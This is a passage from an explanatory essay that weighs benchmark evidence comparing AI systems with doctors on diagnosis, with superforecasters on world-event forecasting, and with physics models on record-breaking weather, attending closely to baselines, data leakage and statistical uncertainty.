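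The share of the published model's gain that the baseline recovers depends on the trivial predictor's score. If 80% of cases have the same answer, always giving that answer scores 80%, and the baseline at 88% then recovers only eight of the published model's ten points of gain, or 80% instead of 95%. The remaining two points may also matter a great deal. In a test on 100,000 patients, they are 2,000 more correct answers. Whether those justify using the larger model depends on which patients they are and what happens to the ones it gets wrong.

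## Doctors and models compared on recorded cases

Medicine has its own kind of benchmark, the reader study, in which clinicians and a model separately judge the same stored cases. Researchers score both against a known answer, such as a biopsy result or a diagnosis that later tests confirmed. The results don't affect anyone's treatment, so researchers can safely test a model on hundreds of patients' cases. The answers are also often more reliable than ImageNet's labels, because a biopsy can show that everyone who looked at the scan was wrong.

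### Mammograms and the first reviews

The best-known early results came from radiology. In *International Evaluation of an AI System for Breast Cancer Screening*, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020) tested a deep learning system from Google on stored mammograms (breast X-rays) from Britain and the United States. They compared the system's answers with radiologists' original decisions. They counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within about two to three years. On the American mammograms, the system's false positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and the share of cancers it missed was 9.4 points lower. On the British mammograms, the differences were only 1.2 and 2.7 points.

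The result again depends on which doctors the system is compared with. In Britain two radiologists read each mammogram, and the British figures compare the system with the first. The system was no worse than the second radiologist, who can see the first one's opinion, or than the two radiologists' joint decision, but it was not clearly better than either. Six American radiologists also reread 500 of the mammograms, and the system's AUC was 0.115 higher than their average. This is the system that Burnell and colleagues cited for missing cancers that all six radiologists had found.

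Researchers need enough cancers to measure sensitivity, so radiologists in a reader study usually see a far higher proportion of cancers than in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has the disease. They also may not have the patient's history, and they know that their answers won't affect anyone. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, found that nine radiologists read mammograms better in the clinic than in a reader study. The comparison can also be biased in the radiologists' favour, because women usually have a biopsy only after a radiologist calls them back. A model that spots a cancer the radiologist missed therefore gets credit only if another doctor finds the tumour before the follow-up period ends.

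Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Clinicians*, reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, the researchers claimed that the model was at least as good as the clinicians. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning that a study's design could have distorted its result. At least 38 of the favourable claims therefore came from high-risk studies. At least half of the studies used four or fewer experts, and only nine collected their cases as patients came in instead of taking them from an archive.

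Newer reviews also cover language models and are no more reassuring. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Performance Comparison between Generative AI and Physicians* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies and found that the models were right 52% of the time on average. Their accuracy was not significantly different from that of physicians in general, but it was significantly worse than that of expert physicians. About three quarters of the studies were at high risk of bias. The review stops at June 2024, just before OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the 52% average is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

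### Emergency patients on paper

Brodeur and colleagues tested these newer models. For their experiment with emergency patients, they randomly chose 80 people who came to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them. OpenAI's o1, its older GPT-4o and two internal medicine physicians each listed up to five diagnoses from the written record as it stood at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency doctor's examination, and on admission.

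Two other physicians, both co-authors of the study, had already read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and determined the true diagnosis. They then graded every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written it. A score of 4 or 5, for an exact or very close diagnosis, counted as correct. A language model had rewritten the lists in a uniform format to hide their source. When asked whether a list came from a person or a model, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

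| Record available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At the first assessment, o1 was right in 51 cases and the two physicians in 42 and 38. At the third, when patients were admitted, o1 was right in 62 cases and the physicians in 60 and 53. The model's lead was statistically significant at the first two assessments but not at the third, by which time doctors had examined the patients and much of the uncertainty had gone.

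The human baseline is the weak part of this comparison. The two physicians differed by about nine percentage points at the second and third stages, nearly as much as o1's lead of 10 to 12 points over the better one in the earlier stages. A third physician could have matched o1, or done worse than both colleagues. The grades were also somewhat subjective, since the two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion.

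News coverage made the experiment sound more like ordinary care than it was. Michigan Public's headline, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), is correct in that the patients and their records were real, but the hospital had finished treating the patients before the model processed any of the records.

The model's largest lead came from an experiment on managing patients in five written cases. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 34% for doctors who could use the internet and their usual reference works, and 41% for doctors who could also use GPT-4. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and doctors with reference works scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. In both experiments, the doctors' answers came from earlier studies.

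### A test that reveals findings on request

Much of the work of diagnosis is deciding what to ask and which tests to order, and a doctor who is given the whole record skips it. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a test that includes this work. They took 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, a long-running series in which doctors work through difficult cases with confirmed diagnoses, and turned each one into an exchange of written messages.

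The doctor or model being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient. For example, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. At each turn, the doctor or model can ask questions, order specific tests or give a single final diagnosis, which ends the case. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the complete case file and responds to each request. It gives a test result only if the doctor or model orders that test, refuses vague requests and does not interpret results.

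Doctors often asked for information missing from the published case. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this revealed what the original doctors had not investigated. The researchers therefore had it generate a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems and judged that none revealed the diagnosis. However, the gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis when it generated these results, so they may have fitted it more neatly than a real patient's would.

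A third language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A diagnosis gets 5 if it matches the published one or is more specific, and 4 if it names the right disease but omits or slightly misstates a detail. Both count as correct, because treatment would be largely the same. A diagnosis of the right general type with a serious error about the cause or location gets 3 and counts as wrong. The grader was OpenAI's o3, which also powered the system under test, so it might have favoured answers phrased like its own. To check, physicians regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with o3 on only five of the 112, and in four of those o3 had been too strict.

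The test also counts costs. A round of questions costs $300, the price of a visit, and ends when the doctor or model orders a medical test. A program looks up the price of each medical test in a list that a large American health system published in 2023. If a doctor asks about symptoms, orders $200 of blood tests and then asks more questions, the bill is $800. The bill leaves out pain, risk and waiting, which can matter more to a patient than price.

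Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used on its own, the language model o3 pursued the antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO's questions to the patient covered hand sanitiser, a blood test confirmed the answer, and the cost was $795.

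Nori and colleagues compared the system with 21 doctors, of whom 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors worked alone, without references or search engines, on the 56 most recent cases. The models' results cover all 304 cases.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
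| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO at its most accurate | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Only the system's budget setting was both cheaper and more accurate than the doctors. The highest-scoring setting cost more than twice as much as the doctors did. Nori and colleagues call the results "superhuman performance". That is true of the comparison they made, in which the best doctor scored 41%, but the doctors were generalists working without books, colleagues or a patient in front of them.

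### The results of October 2026

The version that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 uses newer models and adds a second set of cases and a group of doctors with reference materials. On the 304 conference cases, MAI-DxO got 83.2% right and doctors with reference materials got 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Doctors without reference materials got 22%, according to *ШІ Microsoft перевершив лікарів у тестах на діагностику*, from the Ukrainian technology site PSM. On 325 emergency cases, the system got 80.3% right and doctors with reference materials got 46.8%.

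Most of the system's advantage came from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5, given only a short instruction, got 78.9% of the conference cases right. The five imaginary doctors added about four percentage points, but made no significant difference to accuracy or cost on the emergency cases. They helped a weaker model much more, raising Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

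The savings are less clear. UA.News reports that GPT-5 alone cost about $8,400 per case, and the full system about $3,000 less. IBTimes UK reports Microsoft's claim that the system's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors'. The two reports probably describe different settings, because otherwise the doctors would have spent more than $10,000 per case, over three times as much as the doctors in the 2025 test.

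### The August 2026 article in JAMA

In August 2026 an opinion essay in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, drew attention for suggesting that AI alone might soon provide better care than doctors using AI. It reported no new experiment. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the essay's evidence and its four authors, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

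One of the essay's main examples is MAI-DxO, which it describes as making the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors, at 19.1% lower cost. Those figures match the 2025 test, where the system had 79.9% accuracy at a cost of $2,396 and the doctors had 19.9% at $2,963. The essay's comparison is therefore with doctors who had no references. Against the doctors with references in the October results, the accuracy ratio is 2.3.

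In another study, o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. The cases also come from the *New England Journal*'s conferences, as do the 304 in Microsoft's test and 143 that Brodeur and colleagues used in a further experiment. The three studies in which models beat doctors therefore drew largely on the same series of cases.

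The essay also cites Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians favourably rated 97% of AMIE's attempts to draw out the patient's complaint, against 50% of human doctors' attempts. Interviewing is a different skill from solving conference cases, so this result adds to the argument, though again without real patients. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that in a few studies since 2024 doctors did as well as AI or better. Their claim that a doctor's supervision can worsen the care given by a better model depends on experiments in which people and models work together. Reader studies do not test that combination.

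### Is the comparison fair?

The journal picks the conference cases because they are hard and instructive, and the obvious objection is that generalists were solving cases meant for specialists. Nori and colleagues accept this but reply that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases. They ask whether a model with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. The October study did not answer this question because it included neither specialists nor teams. Giving each case to the right specialist would not be entirely fair either, since sending a patient to a kidney doctor already reveals a good deal about the diagnosis. A better comparison would be with a team that had to decide for itself whom to consult.

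The emergency cases are the study's best evidence that the result does not depend on rare diseases, because generalists do see such patients. The system's lead over doctors with references was 33.5 points on these cases, down from 47 on the conference cases but still large.

Microsoft kept the doctors in the 2025 test off the internet because the conference cases are online, and a doctor who searched for an unusual set of symptoms might have found the published answer. When the later study allowed references, the doctors' score rose from 22% to 36%, so the ban had mattered but accounted for only a small part of the gap. The doctors still could not ask a colleague. Those in the 2025 test had no time limit, but they were under some pressure to hurry because the researchers had asked them to finish as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each, whereas a doctor with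 a baffling patient in ordinary practice can think about the case overnight or wait to see how the illness develops.

The conference cases also include no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint that will clear up untreated, so, as Nori and colleagues point out, the test cannot measure false positives. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone could do well on these cases but cause much needless testing in an ordinary clinic.

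The emergency cases only partly solve this problem. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, Microsoft chose its cases from patients who had an identifiable complaint, were admitted and left with a final diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues also sampled only admitted patients. Most emergency patients go home the same day, and neither study tested whether a model can identify those patients.

Some of the recorded answers may be wrong as well. When clinicians reviewed 71 of Microsoft's emergency cases, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the other records had errors at the same rate, a doctor who diagnosed every patient correctly would score only about 82%. The system's 80.3% would then be either nearly perfect or partly the result of repeating the hospital's mistakes. The true error rate could be lower, because the clinicians may have reviewed the more doubtful records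 and some of the corrections may have been small. But errors in the records could explain the 33.5-point gap only if they lowered the doctors' scores much more than the system's.

Another objection is that part of the work had already been done. Patients rarely give a tidy account of an illness, so a doctor has to notice what matters and write it down. In Microsoft's test, the gatekeeper replies in clinical language, so neither the doctors nor the system had to get the facts from a frightened or confused person. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the later records included the treating doctors' reasoning, and the admission notes contained their assessment and plan, which anyone reading the notes could have repeated.

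Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that cases which clinicians have cleaned up may make models look better than they would on ordinary hospital data. In response, they point to their emergency experiment, which used the notes as the staff had left them. The results also support them, because the model's lead was largest at the first assessment, when the record held only a nurse's notes, and smallest on admission, when there was the most medical reasoning to copy. But the nurse's notes included a presumed diagnosis, and the physicians in the comparison lost the chance to look at the patient, which the model could not have done anyway.

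The last objection is that the conference cases may have been in the models' training data despite the paywall. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's results on conference cases from before and after its training data ended. The model's list included the right diagnosis in 87 of 109 older cases (79.8%) and 25 of 34 newer ones (73.5%), and the team found no significant difference. With so few newer cases, the true advantage on older cases could be as large as 23 percentage points, or there could be none, so the comparison does not rule out a substantial effect of memory.

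Nori and colleagues had a better check. They hid the 56 latest cases from MAI-DxO's developers until the design was final, and most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the rest. This check is weaker for newer models, which train on newer text, and the October results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The emergency cases are less likely to have leaked into training data because they come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database that researchers can use only after signing an agreement. Its records come from Beth Israel Deaconess, as did the 76 patients in the study by Brodeur and colleagues, so neither emergency result is evidence of how the models would do at another hospital.

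Microsoft's next study will also take place at Beth Israel Deaconess, but with new patients. Those who consent will talk to the system while receiving their usual care, so it will have to collect their histories itself, before anyone has recorded a diagnosis. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

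## Forecasts of world events scored against experts

The patients in those studies already had a recorded diagnosis when the models processed their files, and some of the published cases may have been in the models' training data. Forecasts of world events avoid this problem because the events haven't happened yet. If a model in June gives a government a 30% chance of falling by September, it cannot have memorised the outcome. Scoring the forecast doesn't depend on labellers' opinions either, because by October it will be public knowledge whether the government fell.

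Researchers also run backtests, in which they ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened and try to keep later news from it. Backtests are much faster than live forecasts, but they carry a risk of leakage that live forecasts avoid.

### The forecasters and the contests

The forecasters in these comparisons are a stronger human baseline than most. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it with a team of volunteers, and those with the best records became known as superforecasters. In September 2026 the Hindustan Times cited a study in which superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

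ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The benchmark has two kinds of question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Programs generate "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

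The benchmark adjusts each forecast's Brier score, which is its squared error, for the difficulty of the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, reports that the adjustment for market questions subtracts the squared error of the market price. If a forecaster gave an event 80%, the market gave it 60%, and it happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The public leaderboard converts the results to a scale on which, according to Epoch AI, 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect.

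The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest on a forecasting website, open to people and bots, with about 50 questions. In summer 2026 one question was how much Brent crude oil would cost. Entrants can update their forecasts, and those who are closest to the right answer for longest get the most points.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the one for spring 2026. Metaculus chose ten "Pros" for their excellent records, and they answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it, and the bots could not see their forecasts. The bot team was the ten bots that scored best on the other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the shared ones.

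### From clear defeat to a near tie

When superforecasters first took ForecastBench's questions, in July 2024, they had a Brier score of 0.111. The best language model scored 0.133 and members of the public scored 0.145. The Pros beat the bots in the same period. Metaculus gives these results for the team of top bots:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
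| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the bot team's probability for the actual outcome and the Pro team's. A score of zero is a tie. If the Pros gave the outcome 80%, for example, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 79%. The bots' scores got worse in early 2025 even though the models were improving, but the uncertainty intervals are wide enough that chance in the choice of questions could explain the decline.

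In November 2025, Alur, Stadie and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater claimed to have matched superforecasters. Their paper, *AIA Forecaster*, describes a system in which several copies of a language model search the news and each produce a forecast. Another copy identifies disagreements between the forecasts and searches again to resolve them. A formula then moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right. The system scored 0.108 on the ForecastBench questions from July 2024, against the superforecasters' 0.111.

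This was a backtest, and Alur and colleagues show how easily later information can leak into one. A system forecasting whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024 might search for analysis of the stock and find an article that gives the outcome. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained later information. They used a language model to detect such leaks, but people who checked 502 searches found 25 leaks, 9 of which the model had missed.

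The system also did worse than the market price on a harder test, which used 322 prediction markets on subjects such as politics and economics. It made forecasts at five dates for each market and scored 0.126, while the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). Combining the system's forecasts with the price gave a better score than the price alone, so the system had found some information that traders had missed.

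In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still placed its professional forecasters (Pros) ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. That projection was based on models running on a standard prompt, and the best specialised bots were already closer to the Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −0.26 against the Pros that summer. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. If the Pros gave 80% to the outcome that occurred, that margin means the bots' equivalent forecast could be between about 75% and 85%.

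### The parity claim of July 2026

In its July analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked first, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no named AI system had done before.

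For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in Cassi's direction 41% of the time. This result is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't establish it, because a small test often gives a high p-value even when one side is better. To establish it, researchers would have to show that any difference is too small to matter.

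The confidence intervals are too wide to show that AI leads the superforecasters. The institute notes that many of them overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. On market questions, where lower scores are better, Dominus calculated a 95% interval of −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi's adjusted score of −0.0220, and −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters' −0.0173. If the two scores are independent, the true difference could be anything from about 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. The superforecasters could therefore be as far ahead of Cassi as they are ahead of the market price, which they beat by 0.017.

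The AI systems also answered later questions than the superforecasters, who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have been resolved so far. The institute adjusts statistically for the difference in questions, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Dominus estimates that the different mix of market questions barely affects the comparison, but this estimate doesn't show how the same superforecasters would do today.

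Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams consistently beat individuals, and that they hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The objection is only partly right, because the human score uses the median of about eight people's forecasts per question. The score therefore already benefits from combining opinions, but it leaves out whatever the forecasters would have gained from discussion. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

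More seriously, both sides could see a market price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market trackers.

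Questions that nobody bets on have no market price to start from. Alur and colleagues tested how much the price helped their system on the ForecastBench questions that came from markets. The system scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). The system therefore forecast well without the price, but superforecasters scored 0.074 on the same questions.

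### A cup and a fortune

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. In the spring contest, people had taken the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). At that point, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest.

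With hundreds of entrants and about 50 questions, the winner was almost certainly lucky as well as skilled. Only two of the top ten people in spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer. Taking three of the top five places is harder to attribute to luck than a single win. If 10 of 50 equally skilled contenders were bots, for example, the bots would take at least three of the top five places about 5% of the time.

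But that calculation assumes that each bot's luck is independent, and bots that use similar language models tend to be right and wrong together. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.62 between different models' errors on recent questions. If a summer's events happened to suit one bot, they would probably have suited several.

The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot was also leading a separate Metaculus contest for AI systems, which suggests that its victory was more than luck. But the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters. In Wilson's results for the same summer, four of the ten Pros beat every one of the 274 bots. The best people were apparently still better than any single bot, though a team of the top ten bots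 roughly tied with the team of Pros.

Trading profits are weaker evidence, because traders who make money have good reason to publicize it and nobody has counted those whose bots lost money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September. Someone who starts with $35 and wins 16 fair double-or-nothing bets in a row, staking everything each time, ends up with $2.3 million. The chance of this is 1 in 65,536, so if enough people try, one of them will probably succeed.

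The Preseen fortune is unlikely to be pure luck of this kind, because the bots can spread their money over hundreds of markets. But a bot can make money without being more accurate than a superforecaster, by betting on obvious pricing mistakes before anyone else notices them. Astral Codex Ten points out that a person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced bet, while a bot can place hundreds a week. The developer didn't expect to repeat the feat, because his bot had already taken the easy money.

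### Language models and the systems built around them

The successful entrants combine language models with a good deal of supporting software. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters out old or irrelevant results, and has several models forecast. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

A language model on its own does much worse. Li and colleagues gave six models only the text of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, with no search and no prices. On the more recent half, a forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. Four of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the newer versions were no better than the older ones. Even these modest scores may overstate the models' skill. The recent questions start at the end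 of June 2025, and three of the four models have stated or estimated training cutoffs after that date, so they may have known some of the answers.

Market prices improve the forecasts of plain language models more than those of the systems built around them. ForecastBench runs its own plain models with and without the market price, and Dominus puts their typical scores on the leaderboard's scale at 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9, so the models lost accuracy by departing from it.

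Metaculus runs bots that all use the same short prompt with search results and differ mainly in their language model. The best of them came second of 96 bots in the spring 2025 tournament but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, after other developers had learned to build better systems. Combining more bots is not a substitute for building better ones. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of the best ten.

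In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten estimated that plain models were about six months behind the specialised systems, so the July result may not apply to a probability that someone gets from a chatbot.

### The forecasts that decisions need

Even if the best systems are only about as accurate as superforecasters, they are far cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times, a panel of superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A small charity or a local health department could afford FutureSearch but rarely a panel.

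But the contests include many questions that no important decision depends on. Alur and colleagues complain that ForecastBench includes chess players' ratings and that Metaculus has asked about podcast rankings. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, adds that decision-makers struggle to use a single probability and also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. AI systems can answer these questions quickly, but the leaderboards don't score those answers.

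Most of the evidence also covers short periods. The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers skew toward the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks that people still forecast better than AI years ahead, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

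For now, people can only compare long-range forecasts with each other. When Astral Codex Ten asked for the chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040, FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is some reassurance that the systems reason well, but all three forecasts may be wrong for the same reason.

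Superforecasters may not be the right benchmark over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. The two groups did equally well overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. A system that matches superforecasters on next month's news may therefore not match the best available forecasters on questions about the next three years.

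Ordinary scoring rules barely penalize mistakes about rare events. Suppose 100 independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster says 1% for each, and another says 0.1%, which is ten times too low. There is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better Brier score. Even over a very long run, their average scores would differ by less than 0.0001, too little to show up on a leaderboard. The tenfold error would still matter a great deal to a government deciding how many vaccines to store.

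Forecasts can also be accurate on average but biased on important subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An AI system that relies on crowd prices could inherit those biases.

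According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and the blog counts this among their failures. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time, but repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works poorly when change is accelerating.

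Decisions often depend on conditional forecasts, such as how many people will die of a disease if a government makes vaccination compulsory. According to Astral Codex Ten, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what the condition meant. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems of November 2026 were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but they were still preparing the experiment to measure this.

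Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If 100 cities consider a policy and 20 adopt it, researchers can check what happened with the policy only in those 20. Those cities may differ from the rest, so even an accurate conditional forecast may not give the policy's effect. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which gives them the outcomes with and without the change. The game is far simpler than a real country, but the tests could at least show how much less accurate a system is on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

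## Weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Researchers can score far more outcomes for weather than for elections or wars. A standard global grid has 244,450 cells on land outside Antarctica, and each has a new temperature several times a day. Researchers can therefore study events that are very rare in any one place, such as a July day hotter than any July day there since 1979. This makes weather the best-measured test of whether a learned model can predict beyond the range of its training data, although the test compares the learned model with a physics model rather than a person.

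### How the models make a forecast

Both kinds of model start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which weather centres produce by combining observations with a recent physics forecast. A physics model then uses the equations of atmospheric motion to calculate how that state will change, one short step at a time. These equations apply at 45°C just as they do at 25°C, whether or not 45°C would break a record. The usual physics benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

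An AI weather model learns from past weather. Its training data usually start in 1979 and come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of global weather. The model learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, and it forecasts further ahead by using its own output as the next starting point. FourCastNet, an early model from Nvidia, moves in six-hour steps. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes how Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, combines separate models for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Once trained, such models run at least 10,000 times as fast as physics models.

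A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is. Small errors in the starting state grow, so weather centres also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 15 of the 50 forecasts in ECMWF's ensemble exceed 40°C, the estimated chance of exceeding 40°C is 30%. The newest AI models produce ensembles too. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, turns random noise into a different possible future state each time it runs. WeatherNext 2, which runs on a Google DeepMind model called FGN, combines four networks and varies each one slightly to produce more forecasts.

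### The records of 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models that each give a single forecast: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. It counted a later value as a record if it was hotter, colder or windier than any value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each cell and time separately.

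Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), with the widest gap at short lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated the ones that occurred. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts had what Zhang and colleagues call an "implicit (soft) cap". Results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

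Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and they expected AI ensembles to share it because the ensembles learn from the same data. The news report *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) made the broad claim that AI models cannot forecast record-breaking weather as well as traditional ones. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

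These results show that the AI forecasts were worse on record-breaking events, but they don't show that a lack of similar training examples was the cause. To test that, researchers have to change the training data and see whether the forecasts change.

### A training set without the strongest cyclones

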